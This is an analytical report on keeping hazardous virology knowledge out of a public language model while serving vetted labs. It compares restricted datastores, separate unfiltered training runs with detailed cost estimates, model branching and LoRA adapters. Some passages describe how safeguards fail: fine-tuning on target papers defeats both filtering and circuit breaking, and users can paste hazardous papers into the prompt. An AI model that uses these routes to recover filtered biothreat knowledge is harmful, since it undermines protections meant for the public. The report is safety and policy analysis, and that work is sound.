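Min and colleagues (2023) had already built something similar in *SILO Language Models*, for copyright reasons. They trained a model on 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put riskier material, such as copyrighted books and news, in a separate datastore that the model consulted only when in use. If an owner objected, the developer could delete the work from the datastore without retraining the model. The model alone did poorly on kinds of writing that its training text lacked, but adding the datastore closed 90 percent of the gap to a model trained on a broader collection. That gap was in how well the models predicted text, so the result is little evidence of whether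 a datastore can supply an expert's judgement.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their models could use supplied text about biological threats. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the papers that the filter was meant to exclude. Each question had to have a single correct answer that an expert would know without the abstract. It also had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered the questions "closed-book", with no help, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

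The filtered models did well on the open-book version, which is the minimum that a restricted library would need.

This result falls well short of showing that a filtered model with access to papers could replace a specialist model. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the test mainly measured reading. The researchers also gave each model the right abstract, but in real use the model would have to find it among thousands of papers. A model that has never learned a field's vocabulary may search badly, and it may fail to detect that a passage is out of date or that two papers disagree. A virologist with a failed experiment may also need an explanation that no single paper contains.

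The test may underestimate larger models, because O'Brien and colleagues used fairly small models that weren't trained as chat assistants or agents. A much larger filtered model could probably search several times, compare papers and reason about what it found. But it would still have to learn virology from scratch in every conversation, using only the pages that fit in the prompt.

OpenAI's specialist models offer some indirect evidence that expertise takes more than access to documents. On a benchmark for finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3 percent on recall, compared with 32 percent for Astra. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Astra already had plenty of security knowledge, so the difference probably reflects skill that came from training. Exploiting software may depend on practice more than virology does, and OpenAI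 compared two trained models, not a trained model and one that relied on documents. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a filtered model with good papers would match a model trained on the subject.

### When the public brings its own papers

If the filtered model can use papers from a restricted library to help vetted users, it can use them just as well for an untrusted user who finds them elsewhere and pastes them into the prompt. Many of the papers a virologist wants are published, so restricting access to the developer's copies doesn't keep them from the public. If the public model can search the web, it may even retrieve them itself. The developer would then have to screen search results and pasted text with classifiers, the same kind of safeguard used for an unfiltered model.

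O'Brien and colleagues think this risk is limited, because a person who can search for a paper could read it without the model. This argument is more convincing for a trained biologist than for a novice, who may find the right paper but not understand it. Language models are good at explaining difficult papers.

Circuit breaking might close part of this gap. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to their filtered models, the models no longer answered the biology questions reliably, even when given the answer. Because this safeguard consists of LoRA adapters, a developer could in principle leave them on for the public and remove them for vetted users. Those users would then have a filtered model that can make full use of the library. This would require a little extra training but no second copy of the full weights.

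Combining filtering with circuit breaking did not stop an attacker who could change the weights. Every model that O'Brien and colleagues tested, including those with both defenses, failed when fine-tuned on the target material and then given the relevant abstract. A developer with closed weights can prevent this by not letting untrusted users fine-tune the model. With open weights, anyone could remove the adapters and build their own library.

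## What would a second, unfiltered training run cost, and would it match the public model?

The developer runs the same training program twice, once on filtered text and once on the full, unfiltered text. This avoids the main weakness of each one-model design. The public model's weights contain little hazardous knowledge for a jailbreak to extract, and the specialist model learns virology in training instead of reading it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering adds less than one percent to a run's computing, so nearly all of the extra cost comes from training the specialist, testing it and keeping it available.

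### The price of one run

The simplest way to price a training run is to multiply the chip-hours it used by the cost of renting a chip for an hour. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, preferred a method that suits developers who own their chips or rent them on private terms. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so a run costs whatever value its chips lose while it lasts, plus electricity. The hardware part is roughly:

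hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

At a depreciation rate of 0.32 a year, a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after one year. By this method, GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million to train, the most of any publicly announced model at the time. The hardware itself cost about $800 million to buy. Training cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those from this method. With either method, training costs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and at that rate the largest run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

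The research group Epoch AI later estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost $490 million. Epoch multiplied an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and got the same total with the depreciation method. The estimate of chip-hours is uncertain because it rests largely on vague public statements by xAI.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that the record training cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. At 2.4-fold a year, it would have risen about eighteenfold. The slowdown may be partly real. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 as a whole. But the closed models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, have no published cost estimates, so the true record could be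 higher.

Outsiders can't work out the cost of a single model from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, because the company treats its chips as one shared pool and doesn't explain how it divides them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers and an estimated $5.93 billion or more to training, research and internal use. Grok 4's $490 million is a usable stand-in for the cost of one frontier run, though a model from late 2026 may well cost more.

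### Repeating the run without repeating the research

A developer spends most of its research computing on finding out how to train a model, which includes running trials at various sizes, generating synthetic data and training some models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of released models, including their post-training, made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing spending in 2024. They put the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares.

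OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Repeating all of that year's final training runs on different text would have added about $480 million, just under a tenth. These estimates are very uncertain. For example, excluding Hailuo, a family of models whose training cost is especially hard to estimate, lowers the share MiniMax spent on final runs to about 12 percent.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as its final run, which makes the final run 25 to 83 percent of the total. That is far above Denain and Wu's later figures, but the estimates measure different things. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the work that led to one model, and their evidence came largely from older models such as GPT-3. Denain and Wu divided by a company's total spending on research computing, including work on models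 it never released.

A developer that has just trained the public model has already paid for the research and has the code, the settings and nearly all the text. It also saves on salaries. Research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely. Engineers would still have to monitor the specialist's run and deal with failures, but they wouldn't have to design the model again.

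The developer would still have to pay for the second run's chip time. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, mid-range values of 65,000 chips and 120 days come to about $370 million. If the developer trained the specialist on the same cluster after finishing the public model, the laboratory would get it three to five months late. Training both at once would take twice as many chips, and if the developer had to buy the extra ones, they could cost far more than the run itself. GPT-4's run cost $40 million, while the hardware it used cost $800 million.

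Renting chips is also difficult when they are scarce. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, and that extra capacity bought at short notice usually costs more. The company earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar of computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that average, $490 million of computing would bring in about $1 billion. This is a crude measure of the revenue Anthropic would give up, because the average includes research chips that earn nothing directly. Still, it suggests that the rental price understates the cost of a second run.

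Anthropic calls the cost of two separately trained frontier models prohibitive. That seems too strong for a single specialist model, if "prohibitive" means that a large developer couldn't afford it. A $490 million run would be about 8 percent of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total computing bill has since grown to nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

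Earning the money back would be harder. About 250 customers pay Anthropic $10 million a year or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Covering the run would take a year's payments from 49 customers at that level, and few virology laboratories can spend that much on software. A developer would need some other reason to pay for the run, such as a government contract or a belief that the public model is too dangerous to release with the hazardous knowledge in it.

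### How the bill grows with more versions

Two versions don't have to be separate from the start. A developer could train them as one model for part of the run, then copy the weights and continue with different text. Let C be the cost of one complete run, k the number of versions and f the fraction of the run that they share. The developer pays for the shared part once, which costs fC. Each version then needs the remaining (1 − f)C to itself, so the total is:

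C[f + k(1 − f)]

If the two models share none of the training run (f = 0), the total cost is 2C. If they share nine-tenths of it (f = 0.9), the total is C[0.9 + 2(0.1)], or 1.1C. With C at $490 million, the specialist adds $490 million if nothing is shared and $49 million if nine-tenths is shared.

| Versions | Nothing shared | Half shared | Nine-tenths shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (public and one specialist) | 2C | 1.5C | 1.1C |
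| 5 (public and four single-subject specialists) | 5C | 3C | 1.4C |
| 16 (every combination of four subjects) | 16C | 8.5C | 2.5C |

The last row applies when a developer wants to switch four subjects on or off independently, which takes sixteen separate runs. At $490 million each, they would cost $7.8 billion, not far below Anthropic's whole computing bill for the first half of 2026, so "prohibitive" is a fair description. Roland and colleagues compared the options using five versions, one with none of the restricted subjects and four with one each, so separate filtering took five times the training compute of a single model.

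The laboratory case needs only the first row. If biologists and security researchers each want a specialist model, the developer needs only three versions, or two if both groups share one unfiltered model. Sharing saves a full training run, but it gives virologists hacking knowledge they have no use for, which makes a stolen account more dangerous.

The formula gives the total compute but not whether a late split works equally well. The shared part of training has to be filtered, so a specialist that shares nine-tenths of its training with the public model has only the last tenth to learn virology. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is much less effective when it begins partway through training, so the developer can't share an unfiltered start instead. With a completely separate unfiltered run, f = 0 and the total compute is the full 2C.

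### Testing the specialist and keeping it available

Post-training is part of C, and a developer with two sets of weights has to do it twice. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024, it assumed that the extra training for reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent as much computing as training their base models. For a $490 million base model, 30 percent would add well over $100 million. The specialist can reuse the public model's exercises and grading programs, but it also needs some of its own because it should answer virology questions that the public model declines.

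The cost of safety testing is harder to estimate. Cottier and colleagues grouped evaluation with experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, so they give no separate figure for it. The developer can't assume that the public model's results hold for the specialist, because the two have different weights and may refuse different requests. Testers of the public model need to know how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge, while testers of the specialist need to know how much it could help a vetted user who turned out to be malicious, and whether it still withholds the few things nobody should get. Much of this testing takes experts' time, and the developer has to repeat it after any substantial change to either model.

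Serving a separate model to a few users is inefficient. Chips read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and when a model is popular, one reading can serve many people at once. With only a handful of virologists using the model, each reading serves far fewer people. Roland and colleagues therefore count multiple deployments as a drawback even when the developer has avoided the cost of separate pretraining.

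Serving the model would cost less than this objection suggests. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so the weights alone need 13 chips, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough. At $2 per chip-hour, running all 16 chips for a year costs about $280,000, or $14,000 per person for a team of twenty. A spare copy would double that cost, and a larger model or very long documents would raise it further. Even at ten times the cost, a year of serving would come to less than one percent of a $490 million training run.

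Dedicated chips would still be a poor bargain compared with sharing the public model's chips. Claude Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, according to the software company CloudZero. At that price $280,000 buys seven billion tokens, and a team of twenty would have to generate nearly a million tokens per person every day for a year to use them. Anthropic's serving cost is probably far below its price, since the company keeps an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. A developer would therefore need even heavier use to justify dedicated chips. A laboratory that runs automated agents around the clock might reach that level, but one whose staff ask occasional questions would not.

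### Why two models from the same recipe drift apart

Two training runs with the same design and the same general text still produce different models, because each starts from random weights and takes the text in a random order. Roland and colleagues measured this effect by repeating their smaller runs three times with different starting weights and orderings. In one experiment with 800-million-parameter models, the 90 percent confidence interval around the average compute ratio on the restricted subjects was only 0.01 either way, so chance seems to have little effect on average loss at that size.

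They trained their models of two billion parameters and above only once each, because bigger runs cost more. A frontier developer would also have only one run of each kind, so if its specialist turned out slightly worse at contract law, it couldn't tell whether the cause was chance or the training data. Average loss can also hide differences that users notice, since two models with equal loss may fail on different questions.

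A developer could remove some of the difference between the two models by starting both runs from the same random weights and presenting the general text in the same order. Some difference would remain, because once one model trains on a virology paper that the other skips, every later update starts from slightly different weights in the two models.

The extra text could even favour the specialist. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the developer has to replace the text filtered out of the public model's data. O'Brien and colleagues did so by repeating some of the remaining text. Their unfiltered model therefore saw a greater variety of documents, but it had no clear lead on general tests. Roland and colleagues' separately filtered models also came close to an unfiltered baseline on general text, with an average compute ratio of 0.99.

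These experiments are the closest available evidence, and they suggest that a filtered public model and an unfiltered specialist would be about equal after pretraining, except on the restricted subject. The commercial pairs of 2026 can't confirm this, because their makers didn't create them by filtering only one model's training data.

The experimental models also didn't go through the training stages in which a larger gap is likely to open. O'Brien and colleagues didn't turn theirs into chat assistants or agents, and Roland and colleagues say they don't know how post-training would affect the separation between subjects. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Two models that begin with slightly different habits will make different attempts and so learn from different examples. GPT-5.6-Cyber's mixed results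 against Sol show that extra training can have uneven effects.

Post-training may also be growing in importance. Epoch AI says GPT-5's training run was smaller because OpenAI had shifted towards post-training and had not yet worked out how to scale it up. The more of a model's ability comes from post-training, the less a developer can infer from two versions having equally good pretraining.

### Keeping up with the public model

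Even if the developer releases two equally good models on the same day, the specialist will keep up only if the developer improves it whenever it improves the public model. According to CloudZero, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, two months after version 5.1. At that pace, a developer that took three to five months to train a separate specialist could replace the public model once or twice before the specialist was finished.

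A developer can produce a new version by giving a finished model more post-training, which costs less than a new pretraining run, and can update the specialist the same way. If, for example, it pretrains a new public model once a year and issues five updates in between, each costing 5 percent of C, the public model costs 1.25C a year, and an equally current specialist costs another 1.25C. Skipping the specialist's updates would save 0.25C, or about $120 million if C is $490 million, plus the cost of testing each update.

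A developer might be tempted by that saving because the specialist model would have few users, but the laboratory would then be paying for a model that fell further behind the public one with each update. Its staff would start using the public model for everything except virology. The larger expense comes when the developer pretrains its next public model, because it must then also pay for a new specialist run or leave the laboratory a full generation behind.

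A developer could at least run the same general tests on both versions before each release and tell the laboratory where the specialist is weaker. It would need to repeat the tests to get trustworthy results, because one model's scores can differ by several points between evaluations.

### Could the specialist be smaller?

If the laboratory mainly wants virology, the developer might train a much smaller specialist from scratch. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so cutting both to a tenth would cut the cost to about a hundredth, from $490 million to $4.9 million.

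Academic models show how low the price can go. Denain and Wu convert a run's arithmetic into money with this formula, in which utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves in practice:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

O'Brien and colleagues needed 3.14 × 10²² operations to train one 6.9-billion-parameter model. The kind of chip in Denain and Wu's estimates peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run would take about 35,000 chip-hours and cost about $70,000. Across Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and price, the cost would be between $38,000 and $176,000. Grok 4 cost about 7,000 times as much as the $70,000 estimate.

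At this price a developer could rebuild the specialist every month, but the model would not be very good at virology. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model did much worse on the biology questions than Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but had far more training. Neither was a biology specialist, but the comparison shows how much a model's knowledge of a subject can depend on the amount of training.

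Training on more virology would help only up to a point, because there isn't much virology text. O'Brien and colleagues' target papers total about 150 million tokens, compared with 550 billion for the whole run. At that ratio, one pass through the papers would cost about $20 of the $70,000. Nearly all the rest would go toward teaching the model language, general science and how to follow an argument, which the public model has already learned.

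A specialist model still needs that general training. Roland and colleagues tried an earlier design called DEMix, which gives each subject its own expert module but has no shared core. They left it out of their main comparison because it did poorly when some subjects had much less text than others. Each module had to learn basic language from its own subject's text, and the small subjects didn't have enough.

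A small specialist might perform worse on its own subject than the large public model does after filtering. Rathi and Radford found that an unfiltered model could match their largest document-filtered model on medical text with about a thirtieth of the computing. If that ratio held for a $490 million public model, a specialist would have to cost about $16 million to match it on the restricted subject, so the $4.9 million specialist would fall short. With word-level filtering, the difference in computing was more than 7,000-fold, and at that ratio a $70,000 specialist would be enough.

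These figures are extrapolated a long way from small models, and the word-level one probably overstates the effect of filtering because it is based on loss. Since filtering had more effect in larger models, a specialist might need even less than a thirtieth of a frontier model's training compute to match it. Still, the comparison shows that a specialist's value to the laboratory depends on how thoroughly the developer filtered the public model, as well as on the specialist's own training data.

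The small model would be much weaker than the public one outside virology, so it fails the parity test by design. The laboratory could use both, asking the small model for restricted facts and the public model for everything else, but this works only for questions that can be split that way. Finding out why an experiment failed may require detailed virology, statistics and careful reasoning in the same answer, and the small model, which knows the virology, would reason badly. The laboratory could paste the small model's answers into the public model's prompt, but this has the same weaknesses as the restricted library and adds the risk that the small model has made something up.

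## Can the missing knowledge be taught to the filtered model afterwards?

The filtered public model already has the general training that a small specialist lacks, so the developer can copy it and continue training the copy on the restricted subject, a method called model branching. This costs far less than a second full run, and the specialist starts out as good as the public model at everything else. It is less certain how much virology a nearly finished model can still learn, and how much it forgets in the process.

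### How branching works

The developer first trains a base model on filtered text, then makes a separate copy of its weights for each specialist. It trains each copy on a restricted subject, mixing in general text to limit forgetting, and then post-trains the copy into an assistant. The developer makes the public model from the same base but omits the restricted training.

Roland and colleagues did the first two steps with a model of 800 million parameters. They trained the base model on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. They then trained each full copy on about 40 million tokens from one restricted subject, with four batches of general text for every restricted batch. Each copy's additional training came to roughly 200 million tokens, a little over 1 percent of the amount used for the base model.

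The rehearsal ratio is the number of general batches for each restricted one. If it is too low, the copy learns the subject but loses general ability. If it is too high, most of the compute goes to text much like what the model has already learned, so the copy learns less virology on the same budget. Roland and colleagues tested a range of ratios on children's stories, using LoRA adapters. As they increased the share of general stories, the compute ratio on those stories rose from 0.82 to 0.90, while on the restricted topics it fell from 1.06 to 0.90. With the smallest share of general stories, the adapted model beat the unfiltered baseline on the restricted topics but was clearly worse on general stories.

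The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the weights. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two open models further on medical text at several rates. At a rate of 0.00003, a model with 1.1 billion parameters learned little medicine. At ten times that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model's scores fell, and the researchers think this was because it had lost some of its general ability to follow instructions. The best rate depends on the model, so a developer would need trial runs to find it. Roland and colleagues trained their full copies at a fifth of the rate they had used for the base.

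### Where to branch

The later the developer branches, the fewer stages of training it has to repeat for the specialist. The published token counts for Olmo 3 show roughly how much training this saves. The table leaves out the restricted training, which every option needs.

| When the developer copies the model | Stages to repeat for the specialist | Tokens repeated | Share of all training tokens |
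|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | Mid-training, long documents, post-training | 195 billion | 3.2% |
| When the base model is complete | Post-training | 45 billion | 0.7% |
| After post-training | None, if the assistant's behaviour survives | 0 | 0% |

Branching before mid-training lets the specialist learn virology while it is still learning quickly. Developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of a run so that the weights settle, and Roland and colleagues lowered it over the last tenth of their run. A copy made before the rate drops can learn the new subject at a high rate and settle once, whereas a later copy may need the rate raised again, which can disturb what the model has already learned. However, branching early means the two versions go through more stages separately, which gives them more chances to diverge.

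If the developer adds the missing knowledge after the base model is complete, it has to repeat only post-training. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used this order in *Synthetic continued pretraining* with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They taught the base model the contents of 265 articles and short books, then trained it to follow instructions. The model could then summarise those articles without having the text in its prompt.

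Branching after post-training is the cheapest option because the copy is already an assistant. But virology papers contain no examples of answering users or declining requests, so training on thousands of them could make the copy worse at both, and even a specialist model needs to refuse some requests.

The developer can repair the damage by repeating post-training, which cancels the saving, or try to prevent it by including post-training examples in the rehearsal text. It can also try to transfer the assistant's behaviour by simple arithmetic on the weights:

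specialist assistant ≈ specialist base + (public assistant − public base)

The difference in brackets is everything that post-training changed in the public model. Adding it to the specialist takes almost no computation, but works only if those changes don't interfere with the ones from training on the virology text. Adding the difference would also transfer any training to refuse virology questions, which the developer would then have to undo.

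OpenAI branched after post-training to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, with mixed results. For a model like Olmo 3, branching from a copy of the completed base model avoids much of the risk to the assistant's behaviour and adds under 1 percent to training. The choice is harder when post-training requires a lot of computing. If it takes 30 percent as much as training the base, repeating it uses far more computing than any other part of making the branch.

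### The dip when training resumes

Guo and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and tested it every 5 billion tokens. Its scores on medical questions fell over the first 5 billion, then rose past their starting point. Its loss on encyclopedia articles about medical terms fell steadily throughout, so the model seems to have been learning medicine even while its scores were falling.

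Researchers call this dip the stability gap. Guo and colleagues attribute it to two competing pressures on the weights, one to fit the new text and the other to preserve old abilities, including following instructions. The preserving pressure is weak at first because the model has forgotten nothing, but it grows as old abilities deteriorate, until the two balance. Consistent with this explanation, scores on common-sense questions fell and recovered in the same way.

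A developer who stops training too soon could therefore have a specialist that knows more virology than the public model but answers questions about it less well. Roland and colleagues would not have seen this in their branched models because they measured only loss, and in the medical experiment loss kept improving throughout the dip.

Rehearsal helps but may not prevent the dip. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), the dip appeared even when training included all the old data along with the new. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a much smaller dip when training shifts gradually from the old task to the new one than when it switches at once.

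Guo and colleagues shortened the dip in performance by training on less but higher-quality text. They selected the best 5 billion medical tokens, went through them about four times, and mixed in general text in the proportions of the original pretraining data. This raised the average score on four medical tests from 36.2 to 40.7 percent with 20 billion training tokens. One pass through all 50 billion medical tokens raised it only to 37.4 percent. Mixing the selected text with 10 percent randomly chosen web text instead gave 38.5 percent. The better mixture contained more general text, about 18 percent, which may explain part of its advantage.

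These gains are small, and the model started near chance on three of the four tests. The same further training slightly lowered the average medical score of the stronger Llama 3 8B. Guo and colleagues suspect this happened because they didn't know the model's original mixture of training text and couldn't rehearse it properly. A developer that branches its own model has the original text, so it should do better.

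### Heavily trained models may adapt less well

Developers now train models on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the same amount of compute, and this may make the models harder to change later. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3 percent worse on several tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

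To find out why, the researchers trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Smaller changes to the weights did less damage but also limited how much the model could learn.

Springer and colleagues didn't see the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had about 430 tokens per parameter, while the 1-billion-parameter model had about 3,000. Llama 3 8B had about 1,900, so if the problem depends on this ratio, some widely used models may be close to having it. The experiments don't establish that it does, and they tested instructions, images, mathematics and code, not a subject filtered out of pretraining. Branching before mid-training would hardly help, because nearly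 all of the training tokens come before that point.

### How well late training teaches facts

Early evidence on teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning was discouraging. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on questions and answers and varied how many contained facts it didn't already know. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its made-up answers increased roughly linearly as it learned them. One possible reason, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites from later work, is that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to produce the words of the answer in unrelated contexts.

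This is a reason not to teach virology through question-and-answer drills in post-training. It is a weaker objection to branching, where the model reads whole documents mixed with general text and learns to answer questions afterwards.

Just training the model on the documents may not be enough, though. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on their 265 articles and books (1.3 million tokens), it answered questions about them worse than before. They attribute this partly to a lack of variety, since a model may need hundreds or thousands of differently worded versions of a fact to learn it. A model trained only on "A is B" can also have trouble inferring that B is A.

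"Synthetic Continued Pretraining" used GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in each article in a small collection, then write new passages on how two or three of them were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After two passes through the new text, mixed with some general text to limit forgetting, the model's accuracy on questions about the articles rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent without access to them. The original model reached 60.4 percent when given the articles and a search tool, so the extra training produced about 80 percent of the gain that access to the articles did. The trained model scored highest, at 62.6 percent, when it also had the search tool. A developer could therefore train a specialist model branched from the filtered one and also let it search a restricted library.

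Yang and colleagues explain the improvement with a simple model in which knowledge is a set of links between ideas. An article may connect A to B and B to C without ever mentioning A and C together. A rewritten passage can state that missing link. The share of all possible links that the model knows after t passages is approximately:

p + C[1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share of links stated in the original articles, and C is the further share that follows from them. Some links take longer to reach than others, so the formula sorts them into groups, with a fraction μ(k) of them having a chance aₖ of appearing in each passage. As t grows, each term (1 − aₖ)ᵗ shrinks towards zero, and the total levels off at p + C. More rewriting therefore brings smaller and smaller gains, and it can't add anything that doesn't follow from the original documents.

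The same method looks affordable for virology. Expanding O'Brien and colleagues' 150 million tokens of target papers by the same factor of 350 would produce about 52 billion tokens, equal to 0.9 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining. Generating them would cost about $2 million at the public price of Claude Mythos 5.2. The developer might need much less text, because important facts already appear in many papers, whereas the facts in a magazine article may appear nowhere else. The developer would also need a model that doesn't refuse to write the material, and would have to guard a large new collection of hazardous text.

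### A full copy or an adapter?

The developer can train all the copy's weights, or freeze them and train a LoRA adapter. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on Meta's Llama 2 7B. They trained it further on up to 20 billion tokens of either Python code or mathematical web pages, and tried adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. The table gives the best coding and mathematics scores, and the average on three general tests near the end of training.

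| Score (maximum 1) | Adapter, rank 256 | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, after training on code | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics, after training on mathematics | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| General tests, after training on code | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| General tests, after training on mathematics | 0.616 | 0.613 |

The adapter learned less than full training did in both code and mathematics. On code, it needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the level that full training reached with 4 billion. It preserved much more of the model's general ability after training on code, but hardly any more after mathematics. Reproducing full training's weight changes would take a rank 10 to 100 times higher than usual, which may explain why the adapters learned less.

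In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reached a more favourable conclusion. The company tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate for each. On ordinary post-training datasets, high-rank adapters learned as quickly as full training and ended at about the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

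The two results are compatible because the datasets differ in size, and an adapter can store only a limited amount of information. Biderman and colleagues also found that a rank-256 adapter matched full training on a smaller set of coding instructions, and Thinking Machines Lab accepts that adapters do worse than full training on very large datasets like those used in pretraining.

A rough calculation suggests that a LoRA adapter could hold the new information in the 150 million tokens of virology papers, but not in 20 billion tokens of code. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter. A rank-256 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so at the same density it would hold about 2.8 billion bits. If each token of new text added one bit that the model didn't already have, the virology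 papers would fill about a twentieth of the adapter. The code would need about seven times the adapter's capacity, though it would fit in the full weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. An adapter may hold less per parameter than full fine-tuning does, because it can act only through a frozen network.

More recent work supports the idea that rank sets the limit. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) finds that higher-rank adapters can memorise more, but that adapters of any rank eventually reach a limit. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), low-rank adapters did slightly worse than full training at teaching a 1-billion-parameter model about recent events, while higher-rank adapters matched or slightly beat it.

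It also matters which layers get the adapters. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the MLP blocks clearly beat adapters on attention, even with about the same number of parameters, and that adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve results further. Roland and colleagues put their adapters only on the MLP blocks. In their tests, adapters did about as well as full copies, but they note that their small restricted datasets and single pass favoured adapters.

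A specialist trained with an adapter can still lose general ability. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two small models trained with adapters to use software tools. One kept about 80 percent of its original score on general multiple-choice tests, and the other kept 61 percent. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters usually cause less forgetting than full training but can cause more when the learning rate is high. A penalty on changes that disturb old abilities reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), but it also slowed learning.

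Forgetting is less of a problem with an adapter because the developer can switch the adapter off. If a virologist asks for help with a grant budget, the system can answer without it. Switching the adapter off doesn't help with questions that need both virology and general reasoning.

### What an adapter saves

Training an adapter takes less computing and memory than full training. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the Thinking Machines experiments, says that an adapter can match full training with about 67 percent of the computing. Training has three parts that take roughly equal amounts of computing: running the text through the model, tracing the error back through the layers, and working out how to change each weight. An adapter leaves most weights frozen, so the developer skips most of the third part. Training also needs much less memory because the program keeps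 no extra records for the frozen weights. According to Thinking Machines Lab, training an adapter takes only slightly more chips than running the same model, while full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many as running it.

The larger saving is in serving, because a full copy needs its own chips, however few virologists use it. With adapters, a server can keep one base model and several adapters in memory and process requests for all of them together. The adapters of Roland and colleagues had about 6 percent as many parameters as their base model. At that ratio, an adapter for a trillion-parameter model would need about 60 gigabytes if each parameter took one byte, which is less than the memory of a single H100.

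Each adapter fits a particular set of base weights, so the developer will probably need to retrain the adapter after updating the public model. Retraining takes around 1 percent of the compute of a full run, which is little enough to repeat for every release. A specialist built this way can stay much closer to the public model than one that needs its own pretraining.

### Recalling facts and using them

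Explaining why an experiment failed requires combining facts and ruling out explanations, but most of the evidence on teaching a model the missing knowledge later comes from measuring loss or asking short questions.

The medical results of Guo and colleagues suggest that extra training helps more with recalling facts than with interpreting cases. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3 8B for each medical test, one with their extra medical training and one without it. The extra training raised the average score from 69.8 to 76.7 percent, but more than three-quarters of the gain came from one test, MedMCQA, where the score rose from 60.0 to 81.4. MedMCQA uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, many of which ask for a single fact. On MedQA, which draws on American licensing exams and often describes a patient whose symptoms the model must interpret, the score rose only from 61.1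 to 61.5. This comparison is weak evidence, because the tests differ in other ways and the large jump on MedMCQA could mean that some training text closely resembled the test.

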